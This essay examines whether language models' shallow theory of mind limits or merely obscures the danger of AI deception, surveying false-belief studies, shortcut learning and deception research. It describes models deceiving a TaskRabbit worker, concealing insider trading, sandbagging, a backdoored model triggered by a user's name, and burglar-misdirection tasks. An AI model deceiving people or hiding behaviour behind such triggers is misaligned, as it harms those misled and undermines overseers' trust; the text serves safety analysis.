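# Does shallow social understanding make AI deception less dangerous, or only harder to predict?

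## Theory of mind, social shortcuts and deception

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict, explain or influence their behaviour. People draw on it when they comfort a friend, teach a class or tell a lie. Large language models handle many social situations well, but they may rely on learned shortcuts, without a working model of what the other person believes or wants. If so, does this shallow understanding make AI deception less dangerous, or only harder to predict?

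One answer is that shallow social understanding makes AI deception less dangerous because shortcuts are brittle. They stop working after changes that would not trouble someone who understood the situation. A liar who cannot follow what the victim already knows will eventually tell a lie that contradicts it, or repeat a good lie to someone who has already seen through it, and this limits the harm.

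The opposing answer is that shallow social understanding only makes deception harder to predict. Most conversations are ordinary, and social shortcuts work in them, so a model that relies on shortcuts can still mislead people. It fails in situations nobody thought to check, and its developers may mistake a low score on a test of social understanding for a sign of safety.

### The false-belief task

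Psychologists have long tested for theory of mind with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. It measures whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. In the best-known version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, a child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could ignore it and still be right by pointing to the marble. In the 1985 study, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis chose the basket, compared with 4 of the 20 autistic children.

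A child could answer correctly without attributing a belief to Sally. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, give a rule that would be enough: people look for things where they last saw them. The rule links a person, an object and a place, without including what Sally thinks.

Whether children really use such a rule is disputed. Some developmental psychologists hold that infants learn regularities in how people behave and apply them in the laboratory. The experiment in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* is evidence against this view. Three-year-olds heard one of two versions of a false-belief story, which differed by a single sentence, and the researchers measured which of two pictures they looked at longer. Children who heard the sentence looked longer at the picture that fitted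 the character's false belief. Without the sentence the story was more ambiguous, and only the most verbally advanced quarter of the children did so. The character's movements were the same in both versions, so a rule about where people look should have applied equally to both. Animal studies face the same problem. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* notes that non-verbal tests usually cannot distinguish a "behaviour reader", which goes by visible cues, from an animal that attributes knowledge to others. Language models now pass the standard task easily, but *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* acknowledges that their success also has a simpler possible explanation than belief tracking.

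### Social shortcuts

Rules like the one about Sally are common in machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned only where the shapes were.

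At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Tests on similar pictures cannot show which rule a network has learned, because all three give the same answers. Finding out requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set, such as ones with moons in the corners where the stars had been. In a real-world case, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Similarly, some rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour were smelling the paint.

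A social shortcut is a learned link between surface cues and a fitting social response that works without representing what the other person believes or wants. An example is "Apologise when a customer writes in capitals." This rule works when capitals signal anger, but fails when a customer's caps-lock key is stuck. A shortcut gives the right response wherever cue and situation go together, so it differs from random error. Geirhos and colleagues judge a rule by whether it carries over to new conditions, which is the right standard for a medical scanner. The standard for deception is lower, because a trick that works only in familiar situations still deceives people in those situations.

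### Associative, causal and planning theory of mind

Theory of mind can be more or less demanding, as an example from *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) shows. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he saw this morning in the north car park. The truck has since moved to the south car park, but his friend Grace predicts that he will walk north. She may have noticed that Harold always goes to the last place he saw the truck. Moore and colleagues call this associative theory of mind, which predicts behaviour from cues that usually go with it. Or she may make the same prediction by reasoning that Harold believes the truck is in the north car park because he saw it there, and that he will go there because he wants Lebanese food. This is causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as the causes of behaviour. Grace's experience of past lunches might also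 help her predict how Harold will react if he finds no truck, but not how he will react to something entirely unexpected, such as finding his grandmother there.

The difference grows when Grace wants to change what Harold does. Suppose he uses the south door of the building only when he believes the truck is in the south car park. Grace can then predict where he is going from the door he uses, but she can't send him south by urging him to take the south door. He will go out and turn north, because his belief has not changed. With a causal model, she can see that she needs to change his belief, and tell him to look out of the south window. This is planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of another person's mind to choose actions that will change what they believe or do. It also supports deception. If Grace wants to keep the truck's location from their officemate Luke, she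 can announce that there are free T-shirts in the south car park, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke does not. Harold goes south and finds the truck. Grace has probably never seen this sequence of events before, so she could not have learned the plan from past lunches.

People also influence one another by habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys the smile, she may come to use the phrase more often without thinking about what is going on in his head. Such a habit repeats what has worked before, without predicting what will follow. Ho and colleagues think it plausible that habits explain much of everyday social influence, and that planning is worth the extra effort mainly when a goal or an obstacle is new. If so, shallow social skill should be weakest in unfamiliar situations. How much that protects people depends on how often a deceiver needs to enter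 such situations. Moore and colleagues found with OpenAI's model o3 that successful persuasion, at least, does not always require planning theory of mind.

### Functional and intentional deception

Biologists recognise deception in creatures that surely have no theory of mind at all. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The western hog-nosed snake, which is harmless, behaves like a venomous one, and if that fails it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out how one can describe such cases without mentioning intentions. They start from a measure that the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses for the information a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q*:

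I(m, q) = log₂ ( P(q | m) / P(q) )

The measure is zero if the signal leaves the probability of the state unchanged and positive if it raises it. Suppose that a *Photinus* female is nearby on 10% of all nights, but on 80% of the nights when a male sees the right flash. The flash then carries log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits in favour of a *Photinus* female. When the flash comes from a *Photuris* and no *Photinus* female is nearby, it still raises the probability that one is, which Skyrms counts as misinformation. Neither Skyrms's definition of deception nor Artiga and Paternotte's depends on the sender's thoughts. Skyrms requires misinformation from which the sender systematically gains and the receiver systematically loses. Artiga and Paternotte regard these gains and losses as typical of deception but not essential to it, and ask instead whether the behaviour has the function of misinforming.

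Behaviour is functionally deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others and persists for that reason, whether or not the deceiver represents those beliefs. Natural selection preserves such behaviour in fireflies, and training can preserve it in a language model if human raters reward answers that have misled them. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, includes a related definition from the theory of animal signals and extends it to strategic silence as well as false statements.

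In intentional deception, the deceiver chooses a behaviour because they expect it to give someone a false belief. That expectation is itself a thought about another person's beliefs, so intentional deception, unlike functional deception, requires a model of the victim by definition. Wimmer and Perner saw this connection in 1983. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) summarise it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, deceivers have to treat the victim's wrong belief as a step in their own plan. The model of the victim can be quite simple, though. "He will believe what I tell him" is enough for a simple lie, but not nearly enough for Grace's scheme with the T-shirts. Poor theory of mind therefore rules out elaborate intentional deception sooner than it rules out lying.

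### Reading intent from behaviour

We can rarely tell from behaviour alone which kind of deception is occurring. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a conditioned response is the likelier explanation. If it stops, that doesn't prove much, because it could have learned that whining fails with people who look sceptical.

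Language models raise the same difficulty. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed or negative evidence available but agree with the user because raters rewarded agreement during training. Or it may have a goal that the false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The user reads the same words in each case. Only the last case is intentional deception, and the first is closer to plain error.

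Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, apply this caution to research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The authors, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which caused great excitement. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on AI:

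- In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing.
- In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. Ordinary obedience explains this equally well.
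- A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though a merely bad move looks the same.

Summerfield and colleagues hold that deception requires a system to mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. They also separate capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do without instruction. One objection is that models sometimes write out their plans to deceive in their reasoning before they answer. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as suggestive, but warn that the written reasoning may reflect only part of the process behind the answer. They also reject the objection that the stakes are too high to wait for rigorous proof, arguing that the importance of a risk should not change how one reads the evidence for it. That seems right, but their argument concerns what studies had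 shown about intent at the time. It gives no reason to think that a model acting from habit or obedience would do less harm to the person it misleads.

Better experiments can narrow the uncertainty. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a device that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and conceals the fact, although it has no aim of influencing anyone's beliefs. To detect such an aim, the paper compares two falsehoods: denying a trade that took place, which protects the profit, and admitting to one that did not, which gains nothing. If a model favours falsehood only when it protects the profit, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading affects its choice. Tests on two families of openly available models found some deceptive-looking answers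 with no such mechanism behind them, but also cases in which what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer. Some models therefore do more than follow a fixed reflex, though this does not show that they developed the aim of deceiving on their own.

### Danger and predictability

How dangerous AI deception is and how predictable it is are separate questions. The danger depends on how much harm deception does, to whom and how often. Deception is predictable if an observer can say in advance when a system will try to deceive, when it will succeed and how it will fail.

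Deception can be predictable to an observer and still harm its victim. Biologists can predict the flash of a *Photuris* firefly very well, but the male that answers it still dies. Predictability also depends on what the observer knows. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Anyone who knows the trigger can predict these wrong answers, but a tester who never uses the name won't see them. An intentional deceiver may be easier to predict in one respect, because an observer who knows its goals can work out when lying would serve them. It may also be more dangerous, because it can adapt its lies to a suspicious victim or to the tests meant to catch it.

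Shi and colleagues argue that deception arising as a side effect of training is limited to the situations covered in training, while strategic deception is limited only by the model's abilities. This favours the view that shallow understanding is safer, but language models are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary human conversation, so the limit on side-effect deception may not be narrow. Much of the danger depends on a shortcut's coverage, meaning the share of real encounters in which it works, and on the number of encounters. For example, a trick that works in 1% of conversations would succeed ten thousand times in a million.

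## How social shortcuts fail, and how much current models still rely on them

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed Kosinski's stories slightly, in ways children can cope with. The model's errors on the changed stories showed what it had been relying on.

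### The transparent bag

One of the stories is about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside it and reads the label. Kosinski followed the story with the unfinished sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" and measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to continue with each word. The correct answer, "chocolate", got 99%. When the sentence instead had Sam open the bag and look inside, "popcorn" got 100%. GPT-3.5 seemed to distinguish what Sam believed from what was in the bag.

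Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and no longer has a false belief. The right answer is now "popcorn", but GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 0% to "popcorn" and 95% to "chocolate".

At least two rules fit the original story. One is to work out what Sam can know, and another is to name whatever is on the label. They give the same answer as long as the label is Sam's only source of information. Ullman wrote other versions in which Sam has a better source or cannot use the label.

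| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Each change removes Sam's reason to believe the label, yet GPT-3.5's answer stays almost the same. The model was following the label, which had an especially strong effect when Sam read it at the end of the story.

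GPT-3.5 did not follow even this rule consistently. When the sentence to finish was "She loves eating", it preferred "popcorn" for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a mistake here too, but then found that a stray double space in the prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word. Such brittleness is hard to foresee, because even someone who knew the label rule would not have guessed that an extra space could change whether the model followed it.

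### Clever Hans and the missing step

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, expanded Ullman's changes into a larger test. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. All of Kosinski's stories involved a false belief, so a model could do well by always naming the wrong contents. Shapira and colleagues added stories in which the label is correct, along with up to four altered versions of each original, for a total of 183 questions. They also gave 15 models five other sets of social questions. The models showed some ability, but they scored lower on the altered stories. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two foods would have given 50%, so the label was misleading them. On a test of spotting tactless remarks, the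 best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the step GPT-4 was missing by adding one piece of information at a time to the transparent-container stories. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at about 20% when the story said "see-through" instead of "transparent", or stated that anyone could see inside. Accuracy rose to 40% when the story mentioned that the character looked at the container, and to 90% when she looked and recognised what was inside. It was only 27% in a control story where she recognised what the label said, so the extra words alone do not explain the gain.

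GPT-4 could therefore work out what she believes when told that she recognises the ice cream, but it did not infer that someone who looks at a see-through tub of ice cream recognises the ice cream. GPT-3.5 scored only 54% even when told that she recognises it. Pi and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, though less than a person does.

Ullman compares the model to a machine that correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 and then fails completely at 213 × 261. Nobody would call the machine 99% successful at multiplication, because its failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. Keller and Eisenmann object that this reasoning treats theory of mind as something a system either has or lacks. In people it varies by degree, and a model that fails altered tasks may still have some of it. The experiments by Pi and colleagues favour this view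 for GPT-4. Even so, Ullman's argument shows that a high score on the standard stories does not prove a general ability.

The failures of GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 show what a social shortcut looks like, but they cannot establish how later models behave.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model can also answer a question about someone's beliefs correctly and then fail to use the answer. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind (describing or predicting what others think and do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's behaviour in response). Models played simple games in which a table set the pay-offs for each combination of the players' choices. Models that predicted a very simple partner well sometimes chose badly against it, and the reverse also happened.

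*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a related gap in everyday situations. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

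The strongest models, including GPT-5, scored more than 95% on questions about what the character knows. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all dropped by at least 30% on questions about what she will do next. GPT-4o-mini, for which the paper gives every score, got 93% on what she knows, 41% on what she will do next, and 22% on whether the action was reasonable.

Scores so far below 50% mean that the model usually picks the action of someone who knows about the mould. It is most likely using a shortcut, because mouldy food and complaints often occur together in text. A deceiver with this weakness could say that its victim is unaware of something and still expect the victim to act as if they knew. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in writing before it answers and scored 84% on behaviour.

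In the October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues consider three possible reasons why a model would fail to use what it can state. The ability may be missing, it may be present but unused unless something prompts it, or the model may represent beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. They suggest that models use what they know about minds mainly when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. That fits o1-preview's result, because writing out the steps gives the model a chance to bring up what Mary knows before it predicts what she will do.

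### Reasoning models on altered tasks

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini on Ullman's changes. They wrote new stories because Ullman's had been online for years and might have been in the training data.

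The transparent-container test no longer gives models much trouble. In the new version, toys are in a see-through cardboard shoebox labelled "nike shoes". GPT-5, Claude and R1 got full marks, and Grok-3-mini lost half a mark on one of two questions. Claude with its reasoning turned off got only half marks. It also said that a character called Jake would believe the false label, even though Jake had filled the box and written the label himself. When asked why, it corrected itself.

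The models still failed on two altered versions of the story. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In both versions, the flower is in plain view when Adu returns. Every model scored zero on both, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the aquarium version. Claude's reasoning summary described the suitcase version as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

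De Haan and colleagues think these two stories are hard because a reader has to picture the room to notice that the flower is visible. They argue that the wider improvement comes from reasoning models becoming more robust, without acquiring new forms of reasoning about minds. They cite earlier research which found that reasoning training helps a model more reliably reach answers it could already reach some of the time before that training. Claude's self-correction fits this account, but it remains a hypothesis because they had no access to Claude before its reasoning training, and Claude with reasoning turned off is not the same thing.

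The suitcase result is also weaker than it seems. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room when he comes back. The new story leaves this out, so a reader could reasonably expect Adu to go to the chest first. Each change was also tested with only one story.

Better evidence that models still rely on a shortcut comes from benchmark scores that de Haan and colleagues took from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and others. The benchmark contains reworded stories like the one about Sally and Anne. The character has a false belief in some stories and knows the truth in others.

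| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A model that had become better at tracking beliefs should have improved on both true and false ones. But when o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, as if it increasingly assumed that someone in the story must be mistaken. The cue is now the structure of the whole story rather than a word on a label. Longer reasoning does not always have this effect, since o1 improved on true beliefs from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort. Both models would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of false beliefs.

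### What the statistics of language can supply

Language models learn from patterns in text, so one can also ask how much theory of mind those patterns contain. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages to 41 open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. In half of the passages the first character is there to see the move, and in the other half he is away. The passage ends with a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two places:

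log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

The value should be higher when David was away, because he still believes the wine is in the garage. It was reliably higher in 14 of the 41 models. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, gaining about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues left out the most advanced closed models and measured next-word predictions without letting the models reason first. Their results therefore provide little evidence about GPT-5, but they show that belief tracking is weak in many of the smaller models that anyone can run.

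The study also found a shortcut that people and models share. Both were more likely to name the original place when the sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for". English speakers often say "David thinks" when David may be wrong, so the word hints at a mistake. This effect was about as large in people as in the typical model, but people responded much more strongly to whether David had seen the move. Human social understanding also includes surface cues, so a model's reliance on some of them does not show that it has nothing else.

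### Games against an opponent that adapts

Games test whether a model can use its predictions about other people for its own benefit, which is closer to what a deceiver has to do than just making predictions about people in stories. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 model agents with 251 people in two games.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player's best choice depends on what the employer is about to do. Here the employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. People earned an average of 0.55 points per round and GPT-5 earned 0.53, which was not a statistically significant difference. The older GPT-4.1 earned 0.37 and shirked in about 95% of rounds. When prompted to predict the employer's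 choice before making its own, GPT-4.1 earned 0.56, so it evidently had a useful ability that it did not use unprompted.

The researchers also tested which strategy best explained each player's choices. The simplest strategy repeats whatever has worked before, much like the social habits that Ho and colleagues described. A more demanding one uses past moves to predict what the employer will do, and the most demanding also accounts for the player's own influence on the employer. This third strategy best explained the choices of both people and GPT-5. Under the ordinary prompt, the simplest strategy fit GPT-4.1 best, but still poorly.

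The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names because models tend to favour certain words. Of the three opponents, one did not try to anticipate the player, one predicted the player's move and countered it, and one expected the player to predict and counter its own move. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. According to the researchers' analysis, GPT-5 consistently reasoned one step further than its opponent, but people did so reliably only against the simplest one.

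A fixed link between a cue and a response would not easily explain these results, because the right move kept changing with the opponent. But the results do not show that GPT-5 understands people better than people do. The opponents were algorithms with two or three possible moves, and a player might learn their patterns without attributing any beliefs to them. People also had only three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors, while GPT-5 could reason first. Players who more often matched their reasoning to the opponent did not score reliably higher, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's lead came from this skill.

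### Belief tracking inside the model

Behaviour alone often fits two explanations, as it did with the label on Sam's bag. Researchers can sometimes decide between them by changing a model's internal activity and seeing how this affects its answers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this with open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*.

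The test used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each text named two colours in random order, so a model could not succeed by repeating the only colour or the latest one. Varying the order exposed a shortcut in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. It answered 87% of a similar set of questions correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the relevant colour came first or last. The 7-billion-parameter models did well in either order.

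Steele and colleagues found two components in these larger models. The "value slot" holds a colour, either the one Anna believes the cup to be or the real one. The "router" determines which of the two the model reports. To test the router, they took its activity from a text about someone's belief about another object, in another colour, and inserted it when the model was about to give the cup's real colour. In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other text. The inserted activity had therefore transferred the choice of perspective rather than a particular answer. Removing the router's contribution from the model OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on beliefs from 96% to zero.

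For these texts, the models keep a character's belief separate from the facts and use that separation when they answer, rather than simply linking a surface cue to an answer. A test of behaviour could not have established this, however high the score. The finding covers very short texts, mostly about colours, and the experiments did not test whether the models use the same components to predict what Anna will do. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe earlier research in which a model's internal record of the facts stayed stable when the prompt changed in irrelevant ways, while its record of a character's belief did not. So a real representation of belief can be brittle, as a shortcut can.

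Nobody appears to have tested whether such representations guide a model's own actions. Van Duijn and colleagues propose altering them while a model plays a cooperative card game in which no one asks about beliefs. If the model then played differently, its representations of the other players would be affecting its actions.

### Where the word "shortcut" still fits

"Shortcut" describes GPT-3.5's reliance on labels well, and it still fits small open models that rely on word order. It also fits some reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 when a story resembles a false-belief task but nobody in it is mistaken. It probably fits GPT-5 when a question about behaviour does not mention what the person knows, although GPT-5 can state the relevant belief when asked.

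"Shallow" describes GPT-5 much less well in games where it has a goal and an opponent to outguess. GPT-5 also scored above people at planning actions that give others false beliefs, in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). But strength in one task does not carry over to every other. Moore and colleagues found that o3, also a reasoning model, did badly at persuading a strictly rational target when it first had to find out what the target knew and wanted.

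None of these studies covers a model released since mid-2026, so newer models may no longer make these particular mistakes. But in October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described the link between representing beliefs and planning actions as brittle.

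## The argument that poor mindreading limits deception

Language models still track other people's beliefs unreliably, especially when they have to act on them. On the reassuring view, this limits how well they can deceive. The argument runs as follows:

1. To keep a deception going, the deceiver has to track what the victim knows and suspects.
2. A social shortcut does not track this.
3. Sooner or later the victim asks questions or circumstances change, and the deceiver has to fit the story to what the victim now knows.
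4. A deception that rests on shortcuts will therefore break.
5. So a model that relies on shortcuts can do only limited harm by deceiving people.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise. The *Photuris* firefly deceives males without knowing what they know, but its trick keeps working because they never get to question it. The last step is also open to doubt, since a lie can do harm before it fails.

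### Mindreading as a requirement for deception

Wimmer and Perner's 1983 study of false beliefs was also about deception. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, a database entry, reproduces the study's abstract. None of the three-year-olds could reliably say where a character would look for an object that someone had moved while he was away, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The character then wants to send a rival to the wrong place, but he is wrong about where the object is, so he will send the rival to its real location. A child who knew only that liars point away from the object would get this wrong, but children who had understood the character's belief got it right 85% of the time.

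That experiment tested whether children understand deception, not whether they can deceive. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review, makes the stronger claim that all dishonest behaviour requires a developed theory of mind, because a liar has to know or infer what the other person knows. Studies of very young children cast doubt on this claim. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, tested whether children would peek after an adult had told them not to, and whether they would admit it. Of those who peeked, 27% lied about it. But 40% of those who had not peeked said that they had, so a false answer at this age need not be an attempt to mislead anyone. The researchers think children's first lies are probably spontaneous. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive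 Function* followed 97 young children and found that their understanding of false beliefs did not predict how their lying developed.

Keeping up a lie seems to take more mindreading than telling one. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, primary-school children who did better on one measure of theory of mind were also better at keeping their later answers consistent with an initial denial. The evidence from children therefore fits the first premise if that premise is about lasting deception, but it doesn't support the idea that every lie needs mindreading.

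Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, applied a similar premise to AI, arguing that a model must understand how deception works before it can deceive its human supervisors. The study tested ten models. In one task, the prompt gives the model the goal of preventing a theft. A burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item, and the model has to point to one. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98% of cases.

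In a harder version, the burglar knows that the model plans to trick him and will distrust whatever it says, so the model has to tell the truth to mislead him. GPT-4 did this in only 12% of cases. In a similar task with labelled boxes, GPT-4 succeeded every time against an unsuspecting burglar and 62% of the time against a forewarned one.

If poor mindreading limits deception, this is the kind of failure we should see, since naming the wrong room works well until the victim expects it. But the weakness was partly due to how the models were prompted, because GPT-4's scores rose to 70% and 73% when it was told to think step by step about what everyone knew and intended. Models also sometimes lost track of which item was where, an error that has little to do with mindreading. Hagendorff expected later models to do better and did not argue that weak mindreading made them safe.

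Even the good scores came under easy conditions. Shkolnikov points out that the prompts stated both the goal and what the burglar knew. The models never had to work out what another person believed, which they would have to do with a real victim.

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, come closest to the argument's conclusion. They propose making theory of mind part of safety testing, and tested 11 small open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. For the questions about false beliefs, which came from SimpleToM, the set that includes the mouldy crisps, the models had to predict what an unsuspecting character would do next. Every model gave the right answer an average probability below 0.6, when guessing would give 0.5. They conclude that these models lack the abilities "necessary for manipulative or scheming reasoning".

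The researchers limit this conclusion to the models they tested and warn that larger or later ones may do better. The conclusion also goes well beyond what the test measured. Stronger models often get these questions wrong even when they can say what the character doesn't know, so a low score doesn't prove that a model cannot represent the victim's ignorance. The researchers did not test the deceiver's side, because they found no suitable set of questions.

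Shi and colleagues accept that strategic deception requires theory of mind, along with goal-directed behaviour and awareness of one's own situation, but they hold that documented cases show current models to have all three. Misleading answers that arise as a side effect of training require none of them. So there is good support for the premise that strategic deception requires theory of mind, but these works do not show that frontier models are safe because they are poor at mindreading.

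### Repeated checks

The fourth step says that shortcut-based deception will break. How soon depends on how its failures are spread, as some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that a lie passes each check with probability *p* = 0.9 and that the checks are independent. The chance that it survives *n* checks is

S(n) = pⁿ

If a deception has a 90% chance of passing each of a series of independent checks, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten and about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty. A trick that usually works on a single check would therefore be of little use for a deception that has to last for months.

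Suppose instead that the trick always works on 90% of victims and never on the other 10%. The average chance of passing a check is still 0.9, but now 10% of lies fail at the first check and the rest pass every check.

Real cases probably lie in between. If a particular victim's checks are independent of each other and each has a chance *q* of failing to expose the lie, the share of lies that survive *n* checks is the average of *q*ⁿ over all victims. This is at least as large as the average of *q*, raised to the power *n*, so differences between victims help the deceiver.

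| Chance of passing each check (illustrative) | Survive 1 check | Survive 10 | Survive 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every victim | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 for half of victims, 0.81 for the rest | 90% | 51% | 30% |
| 1 for 90% of victims, 0 for the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

All three deceivers would get the same score on a test that checked each lie once.

Failures can also cluster by kind of question. A cover story might hold up under nine kinds of question and always fail under a tenth. Its average is again 0.9, but it always fails with a victim who asks all ten. GPT-3.5's mistakes about the bag of popcorn were somewhat like this, because they appeared when Sam had a reason not to believe the label. A thorough investigation would expose a weakness of this sort, but it may never matter in casual conversation, where nobody has a reason to ask the question that would reveal it.

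Some ways of checking a story don't test mindreading. A detective who asks for the same alibi twice is testing the suspect's memory. A language model can usually reread the conversation, so it can keep its story consistent without any idea of what the detective suspects. The argument applies only to checks that depend on the victim's own knowledge, such as a question about a room where the victim happened to be standing.

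### Lying under questioning in games

Hidden-role games provide such checks. A few players secretly work against the rest, who question everyone and vote on whom to remove or trust.

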